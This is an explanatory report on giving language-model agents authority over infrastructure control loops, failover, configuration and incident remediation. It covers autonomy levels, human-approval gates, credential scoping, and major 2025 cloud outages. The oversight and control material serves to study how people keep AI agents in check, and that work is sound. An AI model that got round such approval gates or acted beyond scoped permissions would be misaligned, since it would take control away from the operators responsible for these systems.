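# Language models in infrastructure control loops and consensus-critical operations

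## Control loops, consensus and the jobs proposed for language models

Large online services run on thousands of machines, and at any moment some of those machines are broken. Besides making repairs by hand, operators write software that monitors the machines, restarts crashed programs, steers users' requests away from a faulty data centre and replaces a leader that has stopped responding. For decades most of this software has followed fixed rules that an engineer could read in advance. Operators now give part of the work to language models, which can process the same logs and alerts as an engineer and issue commands. A wrong command can do more damage than the fault that prompted it, so operators disagree about which decisions to give to a model and which to leave to fixed rules.

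### The control loop

A control loop is a process that repeatedly observes a system, compares it with a desired state and acts to reduce any difference. The thermostat is the usual example, and Kubernetes' *Controllers* begins with it. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. It consists largely of control loops, which its developers call controllers.

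Suppose an engineer writes in a file that five copies of a web server should run. Kubernetes stores that number as the desired state, and a controller repeatedly compares it with the number of running copies and corrects any difference, a process called reconciliation. If a machine fails and the controller counts only four copies, it records the need for a new one through the API server, the cluster's central interface. A second component then picks a machine with room for the copy, and the kubelet, a small program on that machine, starts the web server. On its next pass, the controller counts five and does nothing. If it had counted six, it would have deleted one.

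The loop can correct a fault without diagnosing its cause. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* describes a controller that replaces copies that have disappeared for any reason, whether a machine failed or somebody took it down for maintenance. This makes the controller robust, but it can also mistake an unrelated program for one of its copies, because it recognises them by a label. If an engineer starts such a program by hand and happens to give it the same label, the controller, working as designed, adopts it, finds one copy too many and shuts the new program down at once.

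Kubernetes runs many controllers of this kind at the same time, each with a narrow task. A busy cluster may never reach a stable state, and Kubernetes's designers accept that as long as the controllers can keep making useful changes.

### The control plane and the vocabulary of operations

Controllers belong to the control plane, the part of a system that configures and manages the machines. The part that serves users' requests is the data plane. The terms come from network routers, according to *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS). When a customer rents a virtual machine, the control plane has to find a physical host with spare capacity, attach a network connection and a disk, and issue credentials. Once the virtual machine is running, it is part of the data plane. AWS designs its data planes with fewer components and expects them to fail less often. Nearly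 all the jobs that operators propose for language models are in the more complicated control plane.

A configuration push sends new settings to machines that are already running, and it can change a service's behaviour as thoroughly as new code can. Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that, in the company's experience, pushes of new programs or new configuration trigger a majority of incidents.

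Operators therefore use canary releases, in which they apply a change to a small part of the system for a limited time and compare that part with the rest. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to 5% of traffic instead of all traffic reduces the overall error rate from 20% to 1%, because 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. A canary that runs at a quiet hour will probably miss a defect that appears only under heavy load.

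If the canary looks bad, operators roll back to an earlier version or setting that they know works. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, lists rollback among the actions that reduce the harm of an outage before anyone fully understands it, along with draining, which moves traffic away from a group of machines. Mace, writing from experience at Google, argues that teams should measure themselves by how quickly they end the harm to users, and investigate the cause afterwards. But some diagnosis has to come first. An operator who drains a site where a new release is failing may see the same errors half an hour later, when the release reaches the next site.

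Runbooks and postmortems contain much of what operators know. A runbook is a procedure for reaching a specific outcome, such as patching a server. AWS's *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023) describes the simplest form as a checklist. Engineers turn some runbooks into scripts and leave others as text for people to follow. A postmortem is the written record of an incident. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, it covers the impact, the actions people took, the causes and the follow-up work that should prevent a repeat. Both kinds of document are mostly prose, which a conventional controller cannot use.

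### Failover, leases and majorities

Some roles allow only one holder at a time. A database may have one machine that accepts writes, and Kubernetes allows only one active instance of the component that runs its controllers. Failover moves such a role, or its traffic, from a failed machine to a standby. A standby cannot easily distinguish a failed leader (the current holder of the role) from a slow one, and if it takes over too early, the system has two leaders.

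One answer is a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. Kubernetes' *Leases* describes an arrangement in which one instance of a component works while the others stand by, and the lease record identifies the current holder. If renewals stop, the lease expires and a standby may claim it.

Kubernetes keeps this record of its state in etcd, a small database that normally runs as several copies on separate machines so that the record isn't lost if one machine fails. The copies need consensus, which means that a majority of the machines must agree on one ordered list of operations. Each machine applies the operations in that order, so they all end up with the same data.

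The quorum is the number of machines that must agree. For a group of *n* machines, it is *n*/2, rounded down, plus one. A group of three needs two votes and can lose one machine, while a group of five needs three votes and can lose two. etcd's *FAQ* recommends odd numbers because adding a fourth machine to a group of three raises the quorum to three, so the group can still lose only one. Requiring a majority matters because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. If a network fault splits five machines into groups of three and two, only the group of three can approve new entries, and the other two machines must wait even if they are healthy.

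This arithmetic also affects routine maintenance. When one machine in a group of three has died, removing it before adding a replacement is safer, though the reverse order looks more cautious. Removing the dead machine leaves two members and a quorum of two, and the quorum stays at two when the replacement joins. Adding the new machine first makes a group of four, with a quorum of three and only two machines known to work. If somebody mistyped the new machine's address and it never joins, the group can't approve anything more, including the new machine's removal. By default, etcd rejects an addition that could strand the group this way.

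A consensus group usually has a leader, which sends the other members regular messages called heartbeats. In etcd, which uses the Raft protocol, a member that hears nothing from the leader for a set time starts an election. Sometimes the leader is still running but has a slow disk. The developers of etcd want an election if the disk stalls for long enough, because a leader that cannot write to disk cannot commit anything, even if it answers messages promptly.

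### What a language model adds

The idea of computing systems that manage themselves predates language models. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed systems that would do this from an administrator's high-level goals, through a cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. They expected the automation to collect information first, then advise people, and only later act on lower-level decisions.

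An agent here is a language model that has tools and chooses its own sequence of actions with them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, describes a typical case. A service slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns them, runs a few queries to distinguish between possible explanations, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or shifting traffic. Any change must then pass separate checks and a canary.

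Google has built an agent along these lines, called AI Operator. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how it takes in an alert, runs several investigations in parallel, forms and tests hypotheses about the cause and selects a mitigation. Depending on the autonomy level, a person may have to approve the mitigation. AI Operator then waits for a set period and, if the alert has not cleared, investigates again and tries to find a different remedy. This is still a control loop, but between observation and action the agent interprets a large amount of evidence, much of it text, whereas the Kubernetes controller compares two numbers.

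Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that conventional automation can no longer fully cope with services of Google's size, because engineers, helped by AI, change the software ever faster and much of the relevant data has no fixed structure. Google also makes the models in question, so it is not a neutral judge of whether they are needed. Bilal and colleagues are more guarded. In their survey, they describe older methods that trace faults through a map of service dependencies as cheaper to run and easier to interpret, and they treat combining these methods with language models as an open design problem.

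Four jobs are at issue:

- Cluster management decides which machines belong to a system and what runs on them. *One machine in a group of three has stopped answering: should it be replaced now, or will it come back?*
- Failover decides who holds a role. *The main database has been silent for ten seconds: should the standby take over?*
- Configuration decides the settings. *Requests are timing out: should the limit go from one second to five, and on how many machines first?*
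- Incident remediation decides how to end an outage. *Errors are climbing in one region shortly after a release: is the answer a rollback, a drain or more capacity?*

The last question depends heavily on context, some of it in old postmortems, so a model has an obvious use there. A model is much less suited to failover, where the decision is narrow and urgent and a mistake can leave two leaders writing different data. Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, and considerably less for agents that come closer to changing configuration or running a loop unattended.

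### Deterministic, reproducible, specified, verified

Arguments about these jobs often contrast "deterministic" rules with unpredictable models, but they use the word for four properties that need to be considered separately.

A procedure is *deterministic* if the same input and state always give the same output. A decision is *reproducible* if somebody can run it again later and get the same result, which requires a record of the inputs. Google applies this idea to building software, where the same source code should yield the same program this week as last week. A decision made with random numbers can be reproducible if the operator saved them, whereas even a deterministic rule's decision may not be if nobody kept the measurement it used.

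A procedure is *specified* if someone has written down what it must do, precisely enough to judge a given action right or wrong. The Kubernetes controller in the earlier example is specified without being fully deterministic. When it deletes surplus copies, it follows a published order of preference, which starts with copies that are not yet running and later favours deleting newer ones over older ones. If candidates are still tied at the end, it picks at random, and any choice among them meets the specification.

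*Verified* is the most demanding of the four. A procedure is verified if someone has shown, by proof or by an exhaustive check, that it meets its specification under stated assumptions. *Distributed Computing from First Principles* (Odoh, 2025) recommends formal verification for critical distributed systems, to guarantee that they never violate their safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) or liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Verification doesn't establish that the specification itself is right, so a verified procedure can still do the wrong thing.

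Kubernetes' liveness probe follows a simple rule that restarts a program after repeated failed health checks. By the default settings in *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, the kubelet checks the program every ten seconds, counts a reply slower than one second as a failure, and restarts the program after three failures in a row. The rule is deterministic, given the results of the checks. Its specification is clear, and an engineer could plausibly prove that the code restarts the program exactly when the specification requires.

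Suppose five copies of a web server share a sudden surge of visitors. All five slow down, and one misses three checks in a row, so the kubelet restarts it even though it was still working. Each of the other four now carries a quarter of the traffic instead of a fifth, a 25% increase. If a second copy fails its checks and is restarted before the first is back, the remaining three carry a third each, about 67% more than at the start. The restarts follow the rule but make the outage worse by adding load to the copies still running. The Kubernetes documentation warns of this outcome and advises engineers to make sure that a failed liveness check indicates a fault the program cannot recover from, such as a deadlock.

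An agent with access to the traffic graphs might recognise the surge and add capacity, or it might misread the graphs. A language model normally chooses its words by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same alert can end in different commands. Switching off the randomness would, at best, make the agent repeat the same mistaken diagnosis. The harder problem is that nobody has a full specification of the correct response to an ambiguous graph, so there is nothing to verify the agent's judgement against. Engineers can specify something narrower, for instance that no more than one of the five copies may restart at a time, and verify that the controller, whether probe or agent, cannot break that rule.

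## How much authority operators give to models today

An agent that reads logs and suggests a rollback has much less authority than one that performs the rollback, even if both use the same language model. Google therefore grades authority by the steps of an operation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues distinguish five steps: monitoring a system for signs of trouble, investigating the cause, approving a response, acting on it, and planning a series of actions in which each depends on the result of the last.

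### Google's levels

Google's scale runs from L0 to L4, and each level hands one more step to automation.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigating | Approving | Acting | Planning several actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
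| L3, high autonomy | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

Suppose a faulty release causes errors in one region. At L0 an alarm goes off and an engineer does everything else. At L1 the agent names the release as the likely cause, but the engineer decides to roll it back and types the command. At L2 the agent prepares the rollback and the engineer only has to approve it. At L3 the agent rolls back without asking if the incident belongs to a class Google has defined in advance. An L4 agent would also handle a failed rollback by trying something else, undoing any action that made matters worse, and continuing until the service was stable.

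Google asks for more evidence at each level. An agent reaches L1 roughly as soon as the tools exist and engineers use them. For L2, engineers need confidence that the agent reliably proposes the right action, and a safe way to carry it out. L3 removes the person who might have caught a mistake, so the agent must first show a sustained and statistically significant success rate on incidents for which human experts have verified the right answer. Even then, it gains authority only over specific kinds of incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say what success rate Google considers high enough.

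### Finding out what the right action was

Verified answers are hard to get. In an earlier Google podcast episode, *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria, an engineer who builds such agents, said that Google might have 1,000 incidents a day and that in 99% of them his team had no idea how the on-call engineer had fixed the problem. The logs and graphs the engineer had used often disappeared after a few weeks, so nobody could later run an agent on the same evidence.

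Google now asks engineers what ended an outage when they declare it mitigated. The incident software suggests an answer, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. Another tool uses people's chat messages, notes and commands to reconstruct the steps they took.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort the resulting data into three grades. Human experts verify the Gold data. Simple automatic rules produce the Bronze data, which are plentiful but unreliable. A program also produces the Silver data, but Google compares its output with Gold data to estimate how reliable it is. Wrong labels can make an agent look more accurate than it is. For example, if a drain ended an outage but an automatic rule recorded a rollback, an agent that mistakenly proposes a rollback is marked correct.

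Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A language model grades how the agent investigated, and a fixed rule scores the final action. The action counts as correct only if it exactly matches the verified answer, including the program and version, so recommending "a rollback" without naming them fails.

### One alert at Google

When an alert goes off at Google, a system called AI Alert can intercept it before it reaches an engineer. AI Alert has about two minutes to investigate, because any delay prolongs the outage. Its agents search monitoring data, logs, recent changes, service dependencies and similar past incidents in parallel. They attach their findings to the alert, with links to the original data. AI Alert is read-only, so a mistake can mislead the engineer but can't change the service.

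Once someone declares an incident, another tool gives the engineer one credible hypothesis about the cause, with steps for checking it. The engineer still decides and acts, so this is L1. In an A/B test, Google compared incidents with and without the tool and found that the hypotheses cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not state how many incidents the test covered, but the comparison makes this the best-supported gain in their paper.

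They report a much larger gain, roughly 44%, for investigation dashboards. Each dashboard gathers the graphs, past incidents and runbook passages relevant to one incident, and runs automated checks drawn from more than a hundred written by product teams. The 44% applies only to "supported incidents", and the paper describes no A/B test for it. Teams may have written checks for the faults they understood best, and those faults might have become quicker to fix even without the dashboards. The two percentages are therefore not a reliable measure of how much more dashboards help than hypotheses.

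AI Operator can handle an incident from the alert to the mitigation. For critical operations it works at L2, so an engineer must accept the mitigation it selects. For minor incidents it works at L3 and acts alone, although Actus, the gateway that carries out its actions, can send a risky request back to a person. Engineers can follow the agent's reasoning and redirect it at any step. If it cannot find the cause, or the case is outside its limits, it hands over the incident with everything it has found.

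AI Operator looks for a second remedy when the first one fails. Google's scale includes that ability only at L4, so the top levels are less distinct in practice than in the table. Google has run AI Operator on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how often it chose correctly or how many incidents it handled without approval. Google has extended its authority anyway. In the earlier podcast, Ramón Medrano Llamas, a reliability engineer at Google, said that all the agents there, and all he had seen elsewhere, needed human verification before acting.

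### Agents that investigate and leave the decision to people

Other operators let an agent investigate freely but keep it away from most changes. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one such agent, which triages incidents for the team behind Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool. It works out whether an alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. The agent handles each new ticket in a separate session, where it sees an index of 107 playbooks and opens the one that fits. In a representative month it carried out about 250 investigations, which took a median of 13.6 minutes.

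At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's answers were stalling midway. By 2:46 the agent had posted a diagnosis on the ticket, linking each claim to the query behind it. It had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity-scaling problem, and it recommended a next step. The engineer on call read the diagnosis, decided what to do and typed one sentence.

Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. That describes its workload better than its risk, since one bad command can do more harm than thousands of reads. The restrictions on the agent are more informative:

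- Its access to AWS accounts is read-only by default, and the system refuses requests for administrator access.
- Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity.
- The agent may draft code fixes and new alarm thresholds, but a person has to review them.

An agent that can't change production systems can still cause problems through its memory. The Kiro team stores each correction an engineer makes and feeds it into every later session. According to Somarouthu, the software that captures these lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. A false lesson could distort many investigations and mislead the engineers who read them.

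Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for the systems that test and release the company's own code. Claude, Anthropic's model, posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most of its fixes are proposed code changes, which the engineer on call reviews, merges and deploys.

The same Anthropic engineering team gives a separate agent more freedom. The agent manages canary traffic for new features and automatically turns a feature up or down according to what it observes, using the permissions of the engineer who created it. Google prohibits giving its agents their developers' standing credentials, because a single bad prompt could then bring down services worldwide. Anthropic's arrangement is easier to set up, but the agent can in principle do anything that engineer can, including things unrelated to the feature it is releasing.

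### Approval in the cloud providers' products

AWS sells an operations agent called AWS Ops Agent, formerly AWS DevOps Agent. It starts investigating on its own when a ticket or alarm comes in, but it could not change customers' systems until 25 August 2026. According to AWS's newest product page, the agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and nothing runs until the customer approves.

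Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new function on two staged faults. In the first, Takayama deleted a firewall rule, which cut off a database. The agent investigated and produced a plan that included restoring the rule, but it could not carry out the plan because AWS's list of supported actions did not include that operation. The second fault was in a network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama pressed a button to give it, and the agent created the route and restored the connection.

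The agent needs approval to act, and its permissions are also limited. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* is a ready-made set of permissions for what the company calls "operator-approved mutations". Takayama found it surprisingly broad because it covers almost everything except account and identity management. AWS treats these permissions as an upper limit. For each approved action, the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for that operation on that resource.

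Some operations remain forbidden even if the customer approves them. For instance, the agent will not delete a database or a server, so the customer has to do that with their own credentials. It also will not change the permission boundaries that constrain it.

Microsoft lets customers decide whether its Azure SRE Agent needs approval before it acts. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and waits, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts immediately and reports afterwards. In Review mode, the software enforces approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only administrators can approve actions.

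In 2025, Microsoft said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. Choosing Autonomous mode removes the approval requirement. According to Microsoft, the agent can then run any command in Azure's command-line tool, including commands that create resources or change configurations, as long as it has permission for the resource.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems, critical infrastructure and security alerts. It suggests Autonomous mode for tasks such as daily health checks, cost reports and incidents in test environments. Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent for two to four weeks, and then switch a trigger to Autonomous mode if they have consistently approved its proposals.

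This is a weaker test than Google's. Suppose one trigger fires ten times during those weeks and the agent is wrong, on average, one time in ten. If its errors are independent, it still has a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A run of approvals also shows only that someone agreed with the agent each time, whereas Google compares the agent's action with an answer that experts have verified.

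### Acting without approval

Malik (2026), an engineer in Microsoft's Azure networking group, makes the strongest claim of autonomy. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes a system that uses four kinds of agent to repair a large cloud provider's network. One classifies the incident, another plans a repair, a third carries it out on the routers or other devices, and the last checks the result and reverses the change if the check fails.

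Malik also uses levels from 0 to 4, but the numbers don't match Google's. At Malik's level 1, the agent acts after a person approves, which Google calls L2. At Malik's level 2, the agent acts alone and a person reviews the action afterwards, which Google allows only from L3. A "level 2" agent may therefore need approval before it acts, depending on whose scale is used.

Under Malik's rules, an agent must meet set thresholds for a minimum period to gain authority. These include thresholds for its success rate, how often it acts needlessly or wrongly, and how often people override it. It can also lose authority automatically. If it fails too often on one category of incident, it drops to a lower level for that category, and if failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Google's levels govern how an agent moves up, while Malik's rules also cover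 an agent that has earned trust and then begins to fail, perhaps because the network has changed.

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes without human help, taking minutes where people took hours. It acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and customers noticed none of them. These results would justify a good deal of autonomy, but they are hard to assess because Malik does not say how many incidents there were or which causes count as well understood. A 5% rate would mean ten needless changes to a live network in 200 repairs, or a thousand in 20,000. The 90% figure also excludes rare and novel failures, which Malik says still require people.

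All these figures come from companies describing their own systems, and several of the companies sell the system or the model behind it. Among Google, Anthropic, Malik and the Kiro team, only the Kiro team states how many cases its timings are based on. AWS advertises that customers who tried its agent before general release cut their time to resolution by "up to 75%", which is the best result rather than a typical one.

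Vendors are nevertheless offering ways to shorten the wait for approval. At re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, the start-up NeuBird introduced a product in which an agent acts as incident commander, the person who directs the response to an outage. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports the company president's claim that it can build and roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to customers' approvals. Nobody can review a patch in milliseconds, so at that speed the approval would have to be a rule that the customer set beforehand.

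*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service in preview that uses mathematical proof to check that agents will stay within a customer's rules. AWS aims it at businesses whose agents spend much of their time waiting for a person. Such a proof could replace a reviewer who only checks whether an action is permitted, but not one who judges whether it is the right remedy. In early December, AWS Ops Agent still needed approval for every change.

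### What Claude does well and badly in incidents

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie gives a more personal account of why people still make the decisions. Palcuie is a reliability engineer at Anthropic who keeps Claude running, and since about January 2026 has often turned to Claude before looking at the monitoring dashboards. Asked whether Claude fixes the company's incidents, Palcuie says no and points out that the reliability team is still hiring.

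Palcuie calls Claude "superhuman" at observing, that is, at searching logs and measurements. On New Year's Eve, requests to one of Anthropic's models began to fail, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it traced the errors to the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude examined the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them. Claude then found that these belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts with the same email pattern, most of which had never sent a request, and concluded that this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have filed a software bug and would not have called in the account abuse team.

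Claude is much less reliable at identifying causes. When a language model writes an answer, its servers save intermediate results for the text they have already processed. If they lose these results, they have to process many long prompts again, and the load jumps. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when the errors begin. Every time Claude sees such a graph, it concludes that demand has risen and Anthropic needs more servers, but the actual fault is the loss of the saved results.

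Palcuie has corrected this mistake six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions covers this case, but Palcuie expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in the other 99 situations. New colleagues are especially likely to believe the wrong explanation. An agent authorized to act alone might keep adding servers while the actual fault remained.

The Kiro team's agent got a similar question right after an alarm suggested that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two isolated groups of servers, which pointed to uneven limits between the groups. Somarouthu presents this as a success and doesn't say how often the agent gets such cases wrong. Still, the two examples suggest that a diagnosis is safer to act on when the agent has tested it against detailed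 records than when it has only interpreted the shape of a graph.

Palcuie sees the same weakness in postmortems. Claude assembles the timeline well and writes a readable draft, but it tends to settle on one root cause, though outages usually have several. It also lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a team never tested its standby database. Anthropic's engineers therefore tell Claude to mark any passage it is unsure of, and they don't treat a postmortem as official until a person has resolved every mark. Otherwise a plausible error could enter the records that later investigations rely on.

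Palcuie expects models to improve, and would like to hand them routine rollbacks so that engineers can work on preventing outages. But an engineer who only approves what Claude has found may learn little from the incident, and junior staff would lose the easy cases they used to practise on. Palcuie has no answer to this yet. L2 depends on engineers who can recognise a bad proposal, a skill they have mostly learned by handling incidents themselves.

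## How one wrong control action spreads through a system

An engineer who approves a bad proposal does little harm if the action affects one spare server, but can take down a service worldwide if the action changes a setting that every server reads. Operators use the term blast radius for the share of a system or its users that one failure or action can harm. Restarting one of five web servers has a blast radius of a fifth if the other four can carry the load.

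An error can spread in four ways. The most direct is applying one change everywhere at once, which leaves no healthy part of the system to compare with or fall back on. A failure in a shared service also affects the systems that depend on it, even if nobody touched them. Feedback can prolong a failure or make it worse, for instance when users of a slow service repeat their requests and add to its load. Finally, operators often run several identical controllers as a precaution, but if all the controllers have the same flaw and the same information, they all make the same mistake.

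Large outages often combine several failures. In August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables unexpectedly cut the network capacity between Google's data centres in Oregon, and the software that should have rerouted the traffic failed. According to Google Cloud's *Incident affecting AlloyDB for PostgreSQL, Apigee Edge Public Cloud, Apigee X* (2026), the congestion slowed the consensus protocol of Spanner, a database that many Google services depend on. Storage and access control then began to time out, and retries increased. The disruption lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes.

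Three outages in 2025, at AWS, Google Cloud and Cloudflare, are especially well documented. Conventional software caused the control errors in all three, so they show how errors spread but not how often language models make them. They are also extreme cases, since small errors rarely leave a public record. AWS, for example, promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant impact on customers.

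### The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. To reach it, a program first looks up DynamoDB's name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the network addresses of machines that can take the request. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and they change whenever AWS adds capacity or hardware fails, so software keeps them up to date.

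AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes this software as two separate components. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, and regularly issues a new plan. For each DynamoDB address, or endpoint, the plan lists the load balancers to use and the share of traffic each one should get. The Enactor carries out the plan by updating the DNS records. AWS runs three Enactors independently in three separate zones of the region, so that updates continue if one fails.

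Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, that check was out of date by the time it mattered. AWS doesn't give the plans' numbers, but with invented ones the sequence was as follows:

1. The first Enactor confirms that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts work. It runs into unusual delays and has to retry several endpoints.
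2. The Planner keeps issuing plans and reaches plan 120.
3. The second Enactor quickly applies plan 120 to every endpoint. It then starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The first Enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and writes plan 100 over plan 120. It does not repeat its check.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old, although it is now in use. All the network addresses for the endpoint disappear with it.

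This is a race condition, a flaw that causes harm only when events happen in a particular order. Engineers can look for such flaws with model checking, which tries every possible order of events. Here, repeating the freshness check as part of each write would have stopped plan 100.

From 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region got no answer. The automation should have repaired the record with its next plan, but deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying updates. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but not against a failure that affected all three, so people had to make the repair by hand. They identified the DNS fault at 12:38 AM and restored all the records by 2:25 AM. Customers could connect again by 2:40 AM, as the old answers stored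 on their machines expired.

### The collapse after the repair

The DNS fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes. The whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours, so roughly four fifths of it came after the engineers had repaired the original error.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual machines. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical server and must complete a check with that server every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks depend on DynamoDB, and they failed from 11:48 PM. Over the next two and a half hours, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy because they belong to the data plane, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

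When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for recovery and tried several remedies. At 4:14 AM they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

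New virtual machines also need a network configuration, and by then a large backlog of configurations had built up. From 6:21 AM the system that distributes them fell noticeably behind, so customers could start a virtual machine but not always connect to it.

This delay disrupted another control loop. AWS's Network Load Balancer, which spreads customers' traffic over their servers, has a separate system that checks the health of its machines and removes any that fail. That system was putting new virtual machines into service before their network configuration had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The system removed the machines, put them back when the next check succeeded, and repeated the cycle.

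The switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones out of service. Some customers had too little capacity left for their traffic and saw connection errors. As with the Kubernetes liveness probe that restarts a busy web server, the automation reduced capacity because it treated a slow response as a sign of a broken machine. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy machines returned to service. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM.

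Other automation further prolonged the recovery. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, replaces machines whose credentials have expired. During the outage it could not get new machines, and the unfinished replacements left some customers' databases unavailable, the last of them until 4:05 AM on 21 October. AWS's support site had a fallback in case the system that supplies account data failed to respond. Instead, the system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users. A fallback of this kind would also not trigger when an agent misdiagnoses an outage, because the agent still responds.

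In its October summary, AWS said it had disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a single Network Load Balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. For EC2, it planned to add tests of lease recovery and to limit new work entering the system that distributes network configurations as that system's queue grew.

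Of these remedies, the limit on removing capacity applies most directly to language models, because it does not depend on the health checks being right. It would restrain an agent that misread a graph just as it restrains a faulty health check. But if a whole zone really has failed, the limit slows the removal of the failed machines.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

At AWS, the harm spread mainly through dependencies and feedback. Google's outage in June began with one change that reached every region within seconds. Ventrata, whose checkout system runs on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full report for its customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

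Before Google Cloud carries out a request, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within quota. On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to this program and released the code region by region, as is good practice. But the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout, so the gradual release didn't test the code that later failed.

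At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copies quota policies to all its regions almost instantly, because quotas apply globally. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. In a shorter first report, Google (2025) attributed the outage to an invalid *automated* quota update.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had used an existing switch to turn off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read. Service Control lacked randomized exponential backoff, which would have made each copy wait for random, increasingly long intervals before trying again. Engineers had to slow down the restarts, and full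 recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The outage also took down the infrastructure behind Google's status page, which delayed the first public report by about an hour. Some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud and had no signal that anything was wrong. An operations agent that runs on the cloud it is meant to repair could become unavailable in the same way.

Google promised to copy such data between regions gradually, with enough time to detect a problem, even where it has business reasons to update every region at once. It also decided that Service Control should "fail open", so requests still go through if one of its checks breaks. That is reasonable for quotas, because a customer briefly exceeding a limit does less harm than a worldwide outage.

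### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and nearly all of it passes through a program called the core proxy. One part of the proxy uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model requires a file listing the traits it uses. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network to protect customers quickly against new bots.

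Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the proxy had a fixed limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, the code did not handle the error, and the proxy failed. The failure was in the ordinary code that loaded the bot-detection model's file, not in the model itself.

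The bad file reached the whole network, as Google's blank policy had, but this case better shows how a failure spreads through shared services. Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare products use, relied on the core proxy, and so did Access, which controls who can log in to customers' internal applications. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, was also down. Because the login page for Cloudflare's dashboard includes that test, most customers could not log in to change their settings. At 13:05, before the file was repaired, engineers made Workers KV and Access bypass the new version of the proxy, which reduced errors in everything that relied on them.

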